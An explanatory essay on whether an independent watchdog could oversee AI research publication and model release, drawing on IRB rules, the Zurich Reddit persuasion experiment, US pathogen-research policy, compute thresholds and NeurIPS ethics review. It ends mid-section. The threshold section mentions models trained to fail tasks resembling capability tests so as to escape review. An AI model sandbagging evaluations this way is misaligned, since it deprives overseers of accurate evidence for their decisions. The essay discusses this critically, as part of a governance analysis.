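# Ethical watchdogs for AI research: would independent oversight of publication and release work?

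## What an ethical watchdog for AI research would do

An ethical watchdog for artificial intelligence (AI) research, or oversight body, is a group outside a project that reviews decisions to publish findings or release systems. It can give advice, set conditions, or block the publication or release. No such body covers AI as a whole, and researchers and companies mostly decide for themselves what to make public. Universities do have ethics committees, but their purpose is to protect the people who take part in research.

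A dispute over a study of photographs revealed the gap. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Wang and Kosinski (2018) trained software on pictures from dating sites to guess whether a person was gay or straight. The two Stanford University researchers posted the paper online in September 2017, before a psychology journal published it. Given one gay man and one straight man, the software told them apart 91% of the time, compared with 83% for women.

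The software is less accurate at identifying gay men than it sounds. In *Author Note*, a defence of the study last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang give the example of 1,000 men, of whom 70 are gay. Among the 100 men whom the software rates most likely to be gay, 47 are gay and 53 are straight. A government that used it to hunt for gay men would accuse more straight men than gay ones, so the lower accuracy hardly makes the method less dangerous.

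Stanford's ethics board had approved the study, but two advocacy groups, the Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, called it "junk science" that governments could use for persecution. Days later, the journalist Sophia Chen argued in the *Wired* article *AI Research Is in Desperate Need of an Ethical Watchdog* (2017) that the problem went well beyond one algorithm. She wrote that researchers were making up their ethical rules as they went because the existing ones fitted their work so badly.

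Stanford's Kosinski and Wang thought hard about whether to publish. By their account, the results disturbed them, but they went ahead because companies and governments already used similar tools, their own method relied on off-the-shelf software, and gay people deserved a warning. More than a dozen experts read the manuscript before peer review, and two other teams have since replicated the result. All of that may justify the decision, but Kosinski and Wang were weighing the danger of publishing their own paper, and the American Psychological Association, which owns the journal, announced an ethical review only after the paper was public.

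### How an institutional review board works

The committee that approved the Stanford study is an institutional review board (IRB), which many countries call a research ethics committee. In the United States, an IRB gets its authority from a federal policy called the Common Rule, and it reviews projects in stages.

The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), limits the rule to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The project must also have a human subject, meaning a living person whom the researcher learns about through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Private information includes behaviour that people reasonably expect nobody to be recording, and details that they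 reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as those in a medical record.

Some research on human subjects is exempt. For the rest, researchers apply to the board before starting. Certain kinds of study can get an expedited review if they pose no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or in a routine examination. The board checks whether the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects and whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits. It also checks what subjects will learn about the study beforehand and how they will give consent. It then approves the project, asks for changes or rejects it. It can suspend or withdraw its approval later if something goes wrong.

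*Looking before we leap* (2022), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, describes review committees whose members mostly work in the same department or company as the people they review. These members are often unpaid and have too little training in AI. The study drew on workshops with 42 members of AI research institutions and eight expert interviews. The committees traditionally review a project once, before it begins. Many journals and conferences refuse work that lacks a required approval, which gives the committees much of their power in practice.

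### Why most AI research escapes it

Much AI research has no human subject in the legal sense. A team that downloads a million public posts, for example, has interacted with nobody and used nothing private. Jake Metcalf, an ethicist at the research institute Data & Society, told Chen that the overwhelming majority of "big data" research lay outside the federal rules. In Britain, Samuel and Derrick (2019) also report in *Defining ethical standards for the application of digital tools* that a large share of health research using AI needs no ethics review, because it draws on public social media posts, location data or anonymised records. The size of that share is uncertain because their evidence is Samuel's unpublished observations, but the Ada Lovelace Institute found the same exemption in many research guidelines.

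Even when a study reaches a board, the board is not supposed to consider what others will do with the results. Section 46.111 of the Common Rule, in the government's online edition (eCFR), says that a board weighing risks "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", though it may count the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce. Stanford's board could therefore ask whether the researchers treated the people in the photographs properly, but it had no mandate to ask what the police might do with the method in a country that punishes homosexuality.

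One argument for this clause is that a local committee free to weigh effects on public policy, the clause's example of a long-range effect, could block research on policing or immigration because its members disliked where the findings might lead. But the clause also stops committees from considering the central worry about dual-use research, which is that the results of research done for a good purpose could also be used to cause serious harm.

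Two papers illustrate this. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an AI agent that repeats published experiments. Its developers collected professional judgements from people and decided for themselves that this did not need review by an outside board. That seems reasonable, since the questions were harmless. Yet the same ethics statement accepts that automating science may empower malicious people and add to the dangers of AI systems that act against their makers' intentions, and no research ethics rule required the team to submit that much larger matter to anyone. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a team submitted machine-written papers to a conference workshop with the approval of an ethics board at the University of British Columbia. Peer reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system and could decline to read them, and the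 team withdrew all the machine-written papers afterwards. The board protected the reviewers, but its role did not include judging whether the world should have a machine that writes research papers.

A committee that reads a proposal before the work starts also cannot know what the work will find, and in AI the danger often lies in the findings. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore recommends several rounds of review for high-risk projects, including a separate one at the point of publication. Samuel and Derrick would have a committee of academics and lay people check health algorithms at the end of the process, before anyone used them, much as regulators approve drugs. They point to the Netherlands, where police may predict a suspect's hair or eye colour from DNA only with methods that researchers have published and parliament has reviewed.

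The boards have even less reach over companies, because the law does not hold privately funded research to the same rules. In August 2017 a group that included Stony Brook University researchers released NamePrism, a free app that guesses ethnicity and nationality from a name with about 80% accuracy. The group trained it partly on email contact lists from an undisclosed company. No university board reviewed the app. The company held its own ethics review, which Metcalf told Chen was the "weakest level of review", since outsiders could not see how the company had reached its verdict. The Ada Lovelace Institute later found that corporate committees often keep their decisions private and bind outside experts with non-disclosure agreements.

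### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A wider remit would not be enough if researchers could ignore the watchdog's decisions, as an experiment that became public in April 2025 showed. The Reddit community r/ChangeMyView has almost four million users, who post opinions and invite others to change their minds. Posters who are persuaded award a mark called a delta to the person who persuaded them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to join these debates without telling anyone.

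*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous summary, describes how the researchers randomly assigned each new post to one of three treatments. In one, the AI saw only the post. In another, it also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second AI model had inferred from up to 100 of that person's earlier posts and comments. In the third, the team used a model it had trained on arguments that had won deltas. The personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time and the generic ones 17%, against about 3% for human commenters.

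The accounts also used invented personas, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments and found that two-thirds either claimed an identity or made use of the other person's. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. They falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, in instructions reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

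An ethics committee did review this study. It considered the plan in April 2024 as one of four proposed studies, and the only one with AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers admitted breaking those rules. They could do so because the committee's assessments are recommendations with no legal force, as a university spokesperson told 404 Media. In their summary, the researchers nevertheless wrote that the ethics committee "approved" the study.

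It was hard to establish afterwards who was responsible. The university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and only then begun the experiment, so the project was no longer the university's. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that it was unclear whether to investigate the university or the individuals. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), citing the moderators' account, reports that the faculty's ethics commission nevertheless gave the principal investigator a formal warning. When the moderators asked the university to block publication, it replied that it had no power to do so and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because the insights were important and the risks minimal.

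Within days the researchers gave up publication anyway, after users reacted with fury and Reddit's chief legal officer announced formal legal demands. The anger and the threat of a lawsuit achieved what the committee's advice had not, but too late to protect anyone in the experiment, and copies of the summary were already circulating.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, listed the checks she would have made on the Reddit experiment in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She would have asked whether the risk was really low, whether there was another way to answer the question, and whether the knowledge was worth waiving consent. She would also have checked whether participants would learn the truth soon afterwards and have a chance to withdraw their data, and she would have required the moderators' permission. But she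 admitted that she might not have foreseen the AI posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim.

Other researchers have studied AI persuasion without the secrecy. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used participants who had agreed in advance, knew they were talking to an AI and knew that some of what they read might be untrue. Those to whom the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory received a correction before they left. The Zurich team objects that people in such studies may behave differently because they know someone is watching. That is a fair scientific point, but it does not explain why the team never approached the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who ask first.

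The committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments. The University of Zurich faculty's guide for applicants, *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (September 2025), requires researchers to explain any deception as soon as data collection ends and to obtain written consent afterwards for covertly gathered data. The guide has no clause on consulting online communities.

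### Publication, release and who decides

The Stanford paper and the NamePrism app required different decisions. A publication decision is a choice about whether, when and in how much detail to make a finding, code or data public. Academic authors make this decision with the journal or conference that accepts their work, or on their own by posting the paper online. In a company, the employer usually has a say too.

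A release decision, also called a deployment decision, is a choice about whether, when and to whom to make an AI model available. The developer makes it, sometimes after pre-release testing, in which outsiders examine the model's abilities and safeguards. Managed access is an option between full release and no release, in which only vetted users receive sensitive findings, data or models. NamePrism's makers improvised a version of it. Anonymous visitors could test at most 1,000 names an hour, and anyone who wanted more had to ask Steven Skiena, a computer scientist on the team. Skiena turned businesses away and described the process to Chen as "fairly ad hoc."

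A release decision matters more when the developer cannot reverse it. The Zurich team used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. All three were frontier models when they came out, among the most capable general-purpose models of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic run theirs on servers they control and can cut off a customer. Llama is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Meta cannot recall those copies, so a watchdog that wrongly approved an open-weight release could not undo the mistake.

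People often use "oversight" to mean ethics review, safety testing or external auditing, which are different activities. For a persuasive chatbot, ethics reviewers consider whether a project should go ahead and on what terms, including whether researchers may try the chatbot on people who have not agreed to it. Safety testers measure what the model can do, such as how often it changes people's minds, and whether its safeguards stop it from impersonating a rape victim. An external auditor checks whether a company's safety controls exist and work. If the company says that it detects and bans covert accounts, the auditor looks for the detection system and the bans. A model can pass its safety tests and still be used in an indefensible experiment, so a watchdog may need evidence from all three activities.

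### Four tests of whether it works

A watchdog could be a government agency, a university committee or a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs or funds to set rules for its members and perhaps punish breaches. A watchdog of any kind works only if the right cases reach it, it judges them correctly, its judgements change what people do, and the benefit outweighs the harm from delay and wrong refusals.

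NamePrism failed the first of these, since no university board ever saw it. A watchdog's reach depends partly on the law and partly on who decides that a case needs review. When researchers decide whether their own work is exempt, the most confident teams may be the least likely to ask for a review.

Judging correctly means avoiding two errors: wrong clearance, which is approving something harmful, and wrong refusal, which is blocking or delaying something that should have gone ahead. Reviewers can make either error through ignorance. They can also wrongly clear something because of capture, which is when an oversight body comes to serve those it oversees. And they can be given the wrong question and answer it well, which is roughly what happened at Stanford.

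Zurich passed the first test, did respectably on the second and failed the third. A watchdog has to pass all three to stop a harmful project. Suppose half of all harmful projects reach a watchdog, it recognises half of those, and half of the researchers it warns obey. If the three rates are independent, it stops one harmful project in eight. Even if any one rate rose to 100%, three-quarters of harmful projects would still go ahead.

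The fourth test is the hardest to apply, and there is little evidence on the burdens review boards impose or how often they err. Delay is one clear burden. Zurich's committee meets about once every two months, which is a long wait in such a fast-moving field. Wrong refusals are harder to detect, because no victims come forward and nobody knows what the blocked study would have found. The Stanford paper shows how serious a wrong refusal could be. If Kosinski and Wang were right that companies and governments already had the means to do the same thing, a board that stopped publication would mainly have kept the warning from the people in danger.

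## Deciding which papers and models must be reviewed

No watchdog could examine every AI paper and model in depth, so it would need a rule for choosing cases. The rule could be a list of sensitive topics, a description of dangerous effects, or a threshold of computing power or measured ability. The watchdog could also rely on researchers to refer their own work, or add a random sample of everything else. US oversight of biology research has used most of these methods since 2012, and its record shows how each can fail.

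### Lists of dangerous agents

In March 2012, during a dispute over whether journals should publish two bird flu studies, the US government issued a policy on dual-use research in the life sciences. A project needed review if it used one of 15 named agents or toxins, such as the Ebola virus, and would make it deadlier, more transmissible or otherwise more harmful (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). Reviewers could ask for a plan to reduce the risk. If the plan was not enough, the government could classify the research or stop paying for it.

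A list of agents is easy to apply, because scientists know whether their lab holds Ebola. It also keeps the workload manageable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, how much of its work involved the listed agents. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), NIH supported about 200 to 300 such proposals and projects a year between December 2017 and June 2024. Only some would have involved a worrying kind of experiment.

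A list can miss dangerous research. In 2001, researchers created a strain of mousepox that could defeat vaccines, and GAO recounts the fear that terrorists might do the same to smallpox. The list of 15 includes smallpox but not mousepox, which does not infect people. A scientist could deliberately avoid review by working on a harmless relative of a listed virus and learn much the same thing.

A list of sensitive AI topics would probably go out of date faster than a list of viruses, and authors could avoid review by rewording an abstract. If the list named "inferring sexual orientation", a team could submit a paper on face shape and leave readers to work out the use.

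### The four projects that P3CO reviewed

In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, set up a separate review for research that could make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. The review, called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), covered proposals "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen that scientists had made more transmissible or more deadly. It did not use a list. The agency considering the grant decided which proposals to refer to HHS.

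NIH referred four projects to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). *Research Reviews*, a page kept by ASPR, the HHS office that coordinated the process, lists the outcome of each. Two were bird flu projects that had passed scientific review in 2013 but lost money for their riskiest experiments in a 2014 funding pause. NIH referred them in 2018, and HHS approved both with changes. HHS found the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two, referred in 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed. The 2019 project went ahead without that work, and the 2024 project got no funding.

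The reviewers were evidently willing to say no. But the first two projects were left over from the pause, so the rule brought in only two others in about seven years. When GAO examined the process in 2023, it could not tell whether there was really so little dangerous research or whether most of it never reached HHS. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* quotes GAO's conclusion that the wording allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", which left HHS with no assurance that it was seeing every proposal it should. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* explains that GAO asked for a written standard for "reasonably anticipated". HHS had not produced one by December 2025.

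The low number may have a more favourable explanation. When NIH's infectious disease institute tells researchers that a proposal needs the department's review, they can remove the risky experiment instead. If some did, the rule prevented dangerous work without adding to the count. Outsiders cannot check this because HHS keeps much of the information about its risk reviews from the public, a practice GAO criticised in its 2026 report.

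### The biology rules in force now

A new policy combining the dual-use and pandemic rules was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. In an executive order that month, President Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. He also halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. The science office took about 14 months to write the replacement.

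The United States Government (2026) issued the resulting *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026. It drops the list of agents and describes seven outcomes instead:

- making an agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
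- making people, animals or plants more susceptible
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

A project meets the definition, and the government will not fund it, if it seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". If a project only might produce such an outcome, a single independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Experts must see a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome, which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely.

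This would cover the mousepox experiment if experts had anticipated its result. It could also cover much ordinary research, since scientists who study drug resistance often have to produce resistant microbes. The wording is so broad that much depends on who applies it. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网). In the same article, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of risky pathogen research, says the new policy could prove either too loose or too strict.

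The scientist first decides whether a project meets the definition of research that must be reviewed, and anyone applying for federal money must state the answer in writing. A scientist who answers yes has to prepare a risk-benefit analysis with a committee at the institution, then wait for a review that should take no more than 90 days, and may lose the grant, while one who answers no applies as usual. Self-referral therefore rewards even honest scientists for seeing no danger in their own work.

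The policy has some protection against this, because the institution must certify the answer and the funding agency checks it again. A researcher who deliberately gives a false answer can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Scientists must also keep reassessing their work, and if it meets the definition later, they have to stop and report it within 24 hours. This helps with discoveries nobody could have predicted at the proposal stage.

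The review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. Even at the maximum, a false answer has a three in four chance of escaping the audit, and the body isn't required to audit any. But researchers cannot avoid a random sample through careful wording, and the body can use the sample to estimate how many projects the other rules miss. If auditors check 300 "no" answers and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. There could still be almost 100 missed projects among 10,000 "no" answers.

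The policy has two large gaps. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country or organisation of concern, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the agent. A watchdog for AI would have to cover the design stage, because the design may be the most dangerous thing the AI produces.

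The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. The policy allowed 90 days to set up the body, and that deadline passed on 18 October 2026. It gives two different deadlines for the guidance, 120 days and 180 days. ASPR says a federally funded research centre will run the body, but ASPR's page lists no reviews under the new policy.

### Thresholds of computing power and ability

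AI developers can use the amount of arithmetic needed to train a model as a threshold, which has no equivalent in biology. They can estimate this amount before training starts. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while an earlier US federal rule and a bill now before Congress set it at 10²⁶.

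A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed to train a model as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or 1.02 × 10²⁶, which is just over the American threshold. If the developer cuts the data to 15 trillion tokens, the total falls to 9 × 10²⁵, and the model no longer requires review under that threshold, though its abilities are nearly the same. The total would still be nine times the European threshold.

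De Mooy lists other ways for a model to stay below a compute threshold. As algorithms improve, the same computing power produces more capable models, so a fixed threshold covers less of the danger over time. Developers can also improve a finished model with further training that uses little computing power. She accepts a compute threshold as a first screen, combined with tests for dangerous abilities and checks for later changes to the model.

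Capability tests are closer to what people worry about. Testers might give a model a set of software flaws to find and exploit, and send it for review if it succeeds often enough. But a hacking test doesn't measure what a model can do in biology or persuasion, and it can't be run until the model exists. A developer could also submit a weakened version, or train the model to fail tasks that resemble the test. De Mooy adds that several models working together, with access to tools and shared memory, may be dangerous in ways that testing any one of them would not reveal.

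### The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409

The US government chose a secret capability test in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting other officials.

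The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Developers can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, and if it is, they can offer officials access for up to 30 days before its release to other partners. The order says none of this authorises a compulsory licence.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, wrote on X that the NSA decides which models get the label through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Developers may learn how their models scored, but only where officials consider that appropriate. The NSA presumably depends on developers to tell it about unreleased models, so this rule also relies partly on self-referral.

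The government has kept the voluntary framework private too. Axios reported in August that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Conner wrote on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Smaller AI companies object that they cannot see the rules, and critics quoted by Nolan warn that the government may be deciding who gets a head start (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026).

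Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that adversaries who saw the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Developers could also train their models to score just below a published threshold. These risks justify hiding the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but not which kinds of ability count or how the NSA director weighs the evidence. De Mooy points out that export controls have long worked this way. The government published the encryption key lengths that required a licence but kept its assessment methods classified.

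Secrecy also makes it harder to catch the NSA's mistakes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA share the job of developing the benchmark, so the order is a little less one-sided than Liu suggests. But all these agencies are part of the same government, and the order gives developers no way to appeal if they think a model has been wrongly labelled.

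Liu would use federally funded research centres as outside assessors and leave the final decision to the agencies. These centres already do classified work and do not depend on AI developers for money. Her proposal would add time and cost, but the government has chosen a similar arrangement for biology, where a centre of the same type is to run the review body. It would also let outside assessors find errors without making the test public.

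### Four cases under each rule

The table shows how the rules apply to four cases: the Stanford study that guessed sexual orientation from photographs, a paper on making bird flu spread through the air between mammals, a paper on a new way to break a widely used cipher, and the open-weight model from the example above, which took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The entries for lists and descriptions are based on the assumption that somebody has extended biology's approach to AI and cryptography.

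| Selection rule | Photograph study | Flu paper | Attack on a cipher | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of topics or agents | Only if the list includes guessing private traits | Yes, bird flu was on the 2012 list | Only if the list includes codebreaking | Only if the list includes this type of model |
| Description of dangerous effects | Yes, if persecution counts | Yes, greater transmissibility counts | Yes, if loss of security counts | Yes, if reviewers can foresee serious misuse |
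| Compute threshold | No | No | No | No at 10²⁶, yes at 10²⁵ |
| Classified cyber benchmark | No | No | No, though it might select an AI model that found the attack | Yes, if the NSA tests it and it scores high enough |
| Self-referral | Perhaps, since the results disturbed the authors | Yes, if federally funded and the authors answer correctly | Only if the authors see the danger | Only if the developer comes forward |
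| Random sample of 25% | One chance in four | One chance in four | One chance in four | One chance in four, and useless after release |

The biology rules cover the flu paper because biologists and officials wrote them with such experiments in mind. The two AI thresholds apply to models, so they miss all three papers, including the photograph study that prompted the call for a watchdog. Any rule that selects only proposals could miss the cipher paper, since its authors may not have expected the attack to work when they proposed it.

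Only a rule that describes dangerous effects could reliably select all four, but it would also select much else. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 AI papers are dangerous, and a broad description selects 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. The watchdog would receive 18 dangerous papers and 499 harmless ones. It could cope only if someone other than the authors dismissed most of the 517 after a quick first reading and left only a few for full review.

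## Review by research funders and AI conferences

Researchers need grants to do their work and accepted papers to advance their careers, so funders and conferences can make ethics review a condition of funding or acceptance without waiting for a new law. They already read proposals and papers, which gives someone other than the authors a chance to notice a case that needs a closer look. Funders can do this earlier than conferences because they see a project before most of the work starts.

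### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford's scheme grew out of a rejected grant. In Stanford's *Q&A*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls an email about that grant from the philosopher Debra Satz, who remarked that institutional review boards were not looking at risks to society. Bernstein, Satz and several colleagues set up a panel to examine those risks. The university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which funds AI projects across departments, agreed to withhold grants until researchers had completed the panel's review.

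*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how the scheme worked in its first year. Applicants attached a statement of a page or more to their grant proposal. They first described the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Then they named the principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explained how their own design applied them. A team worried that a health algorithm would work badly for Black patients might write that all such algorithms need testing on under-represented groups, and describe the data it would collect for those tests. The organisers added the part about principles because early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely.

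The institute first chose proposals to fund on scientific merit, then passed them to the panel, whose members came from departments including computer science, medicine and anthropology. At least two members read each proposal, one from roughly the same field and one from another. They wrote comments for the researchers and privately scored how much the project worried them. The panel met to discuss the highest-scoring projects and decided which teams had to reply. First-round comments were anonymous, to avoid souring relations between colleagues, and the panel's chairs handled the rest of the exchange. Once the chairs were satisfied, they recommended the project and the institute released the money. The panel could also recommend against funding, but the institute made the final decision.

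One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work. It recognised that oppressive employers and governments might misuse them, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the researchers explained how they would protect data, but not what would happen once a company sold the technology. They eventually promised to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project, and the panel approved the project. That promise might influence other engineers, but it wouldn't stop an employer who bought the sensors from misusing them.

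The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. All six teams seeking large grants and ten of the others had to reply to its comments. The panel eventually supported every project, although at least one member had been interested in vetoing several. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. It is hard to judge whether the panel would have stopped a really bad project, since it never recommended a refusal.

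Researchers from 23 of the seed projects answered a survey. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. If the 12 who did not answer had noticed no influence, the figure for the whole group would be about 38%. Interviews covering 15 projects suggest a smaller effect. Four researchers could name a concrete change they had made, and two of them described significant changes, including one who was rethinking the project's main question around privacy. Another researcher said the panel's comments might have made a difference, but they concerned data the team had already collected.

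These results depend on what researchers said about their own work, and nobody compared the finished projects with the original plans. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know how much the researchers had thought about ethics beforehand. Some had applied because of the review, so they were probably more receptive to it than most researchers.

By 2023 the scheme was expanding beyond its first funder and had received requests to review projects outside the grant process, according to The Stanford Daily. Its current status is unclear, and there seems to be no similar evaluation of its later years.

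The European Union has reviewed grants on a much larger scale. Every proposal in line for funding from its Horizon 2020 research programme went through an ethics procedure, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains. Applicants filled in a checklist, staff or outside experts screened the proposals, and serious or complex cases got a fuller assessment. Funders elsewhere often ask about impact in terms that invite applicants to describe only benefits. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points to application forms that refer to "public benefit" and "societal needs", which give applicants little reason to mention risks.

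A funder can't constrain researchers who don't need its money. Bernstein and colleagues use this to defend their panel against the charge that it threatens academic freedom, since researchers it turns down can look for funding elsewhere. But a team with a dangerous project can do the same, and a company that pays for its own research never has to apply.

### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

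The US government partly solved that problem in gene research. In 1974, the director of NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee amid public alarm about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. The committee later reviewed gene-transfer trials, in which doctors put genetic material into patients. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), an institution that took NIH money for any recombinant DNA research had to submit all its gene-transfer trials, whoever paid for them. Private institutions often submitted theirs voluntarily, and very few trials escaped the committee's initial review.

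Some researchers still tried to avoid the committee's review. In 1980 it emerged that an American investigator had carried out a gene-transfer experiment in Italy and Israel for this reason. The investigator lost access to NIH funding.

The committee did much of its work in public. Members read all the plans and picked out those that raised new or difficult questions. For each of these, they sent the investigator written questions, then held an open meeting where the investigator gave a short presentation and answered further questions. NIH put transcripts and recordings online. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, and the local ethics boards reviewed the same trials in private, so the committee gave patients and other scientists their only chance to hear the arguments.

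At first, a trial at an NIH-funded institution needed the committee's approval. But the growing number of trials in the early 1990s, many of them similar, strained the process, and the FDA took over the main responsibility for reviewing them. NIH proposed abolishing the committee in 1996. After public resistance, it kept the committee but ended its power to approve trials. Researchers still had to submit their plans but no longer had to follow the committee's advice.

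In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene-transfer trial. Investigators found conflicts of interest, and failures in how researchers reported serious harm to patients and how the FDA shared information with NIH. Many researchers had sent reports of harm to the FDA but not to NIH, so the NIH committee that reviewed trial plans couldn't respond to them. NIH and the FDA later built a shared database for these reports. NIH also moved the committee's public reviews ahead of the local boards' decisions, so that the boards could use the committee's advice.

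The committee discussed all trials in public in 1992, 37% in 2002 and 20% in 2012. In December 2013 the Institute of Medicine advised NIH to limit the reviews to trials that other regulators could not assess adequately and that posed an unfamiliar risk, such as a delivery method never used in people. The NIH director could add cases that raised serious social or ethical concerns. Many of the original fears, such as the accidental creation of infectious organisms, had not come true. Most of the individual reviews no longer added anything and might be slowing research, according to Medical Xpress' *New IOM report assesses oversight of clinical gene transfer protocols* (2013). In 2019 NIH ended the reviews of individual trials and gave the committee a broader role advising on new biotechnologies.

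An AI watchdog could likewise start by closely reviewing each new kind of system and relax as evidence of safety built up. But NIH could reduce its own review because the FDA and the local boards still had to approve every trial. The United States has no AI regulator with comparable powers, so new systems might go unchecked if a watchdog there relaxed its reviews.

### Ethics review at NeurIPS

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest. In 2020 its organisers told all authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work, covering good and bad consequences for society. They also let the reviewers who judge a paper's technical quality flag it for a separate ethics review.

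Authors who saw no consequences could say so in their statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) quotes an example: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that the statements discussed harms and limitations unevenly. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) recounts that the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist after one year. Authors still fill in a checklist, and they can discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper.

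Under the NeurIPS (2026) rules for this year's conference, ethics review mainly begins when someone on the programme committee flags a paper. Volunteer ethics reviewers then read up to five papers each, most of them during two weeks in July. They describe the risks and suggest ways to reduce them. The programme committee alone decides whether to accept the paper, and it rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. The organisers do not reveal which papers reviewers have flagged. If a paper is accepted, its authors can choose whether to publish its ethics reviews.

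The reviewers work from a code of ethics that covers much more than the protection of research subjects. NeurIPS states in its handbook that it refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and that surveillance should not be used to predict sexuality. A reviewer who received the Stanford photograph study today would have a written reason to flag it. But the study appeared in a psychology journal, where the NeurIPS code does not apply.

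The table gives the published figures, with a dash where the organisers' reports give no number. NeurIPS runs a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, the collections of data and tests that researchers use to train and compare models.

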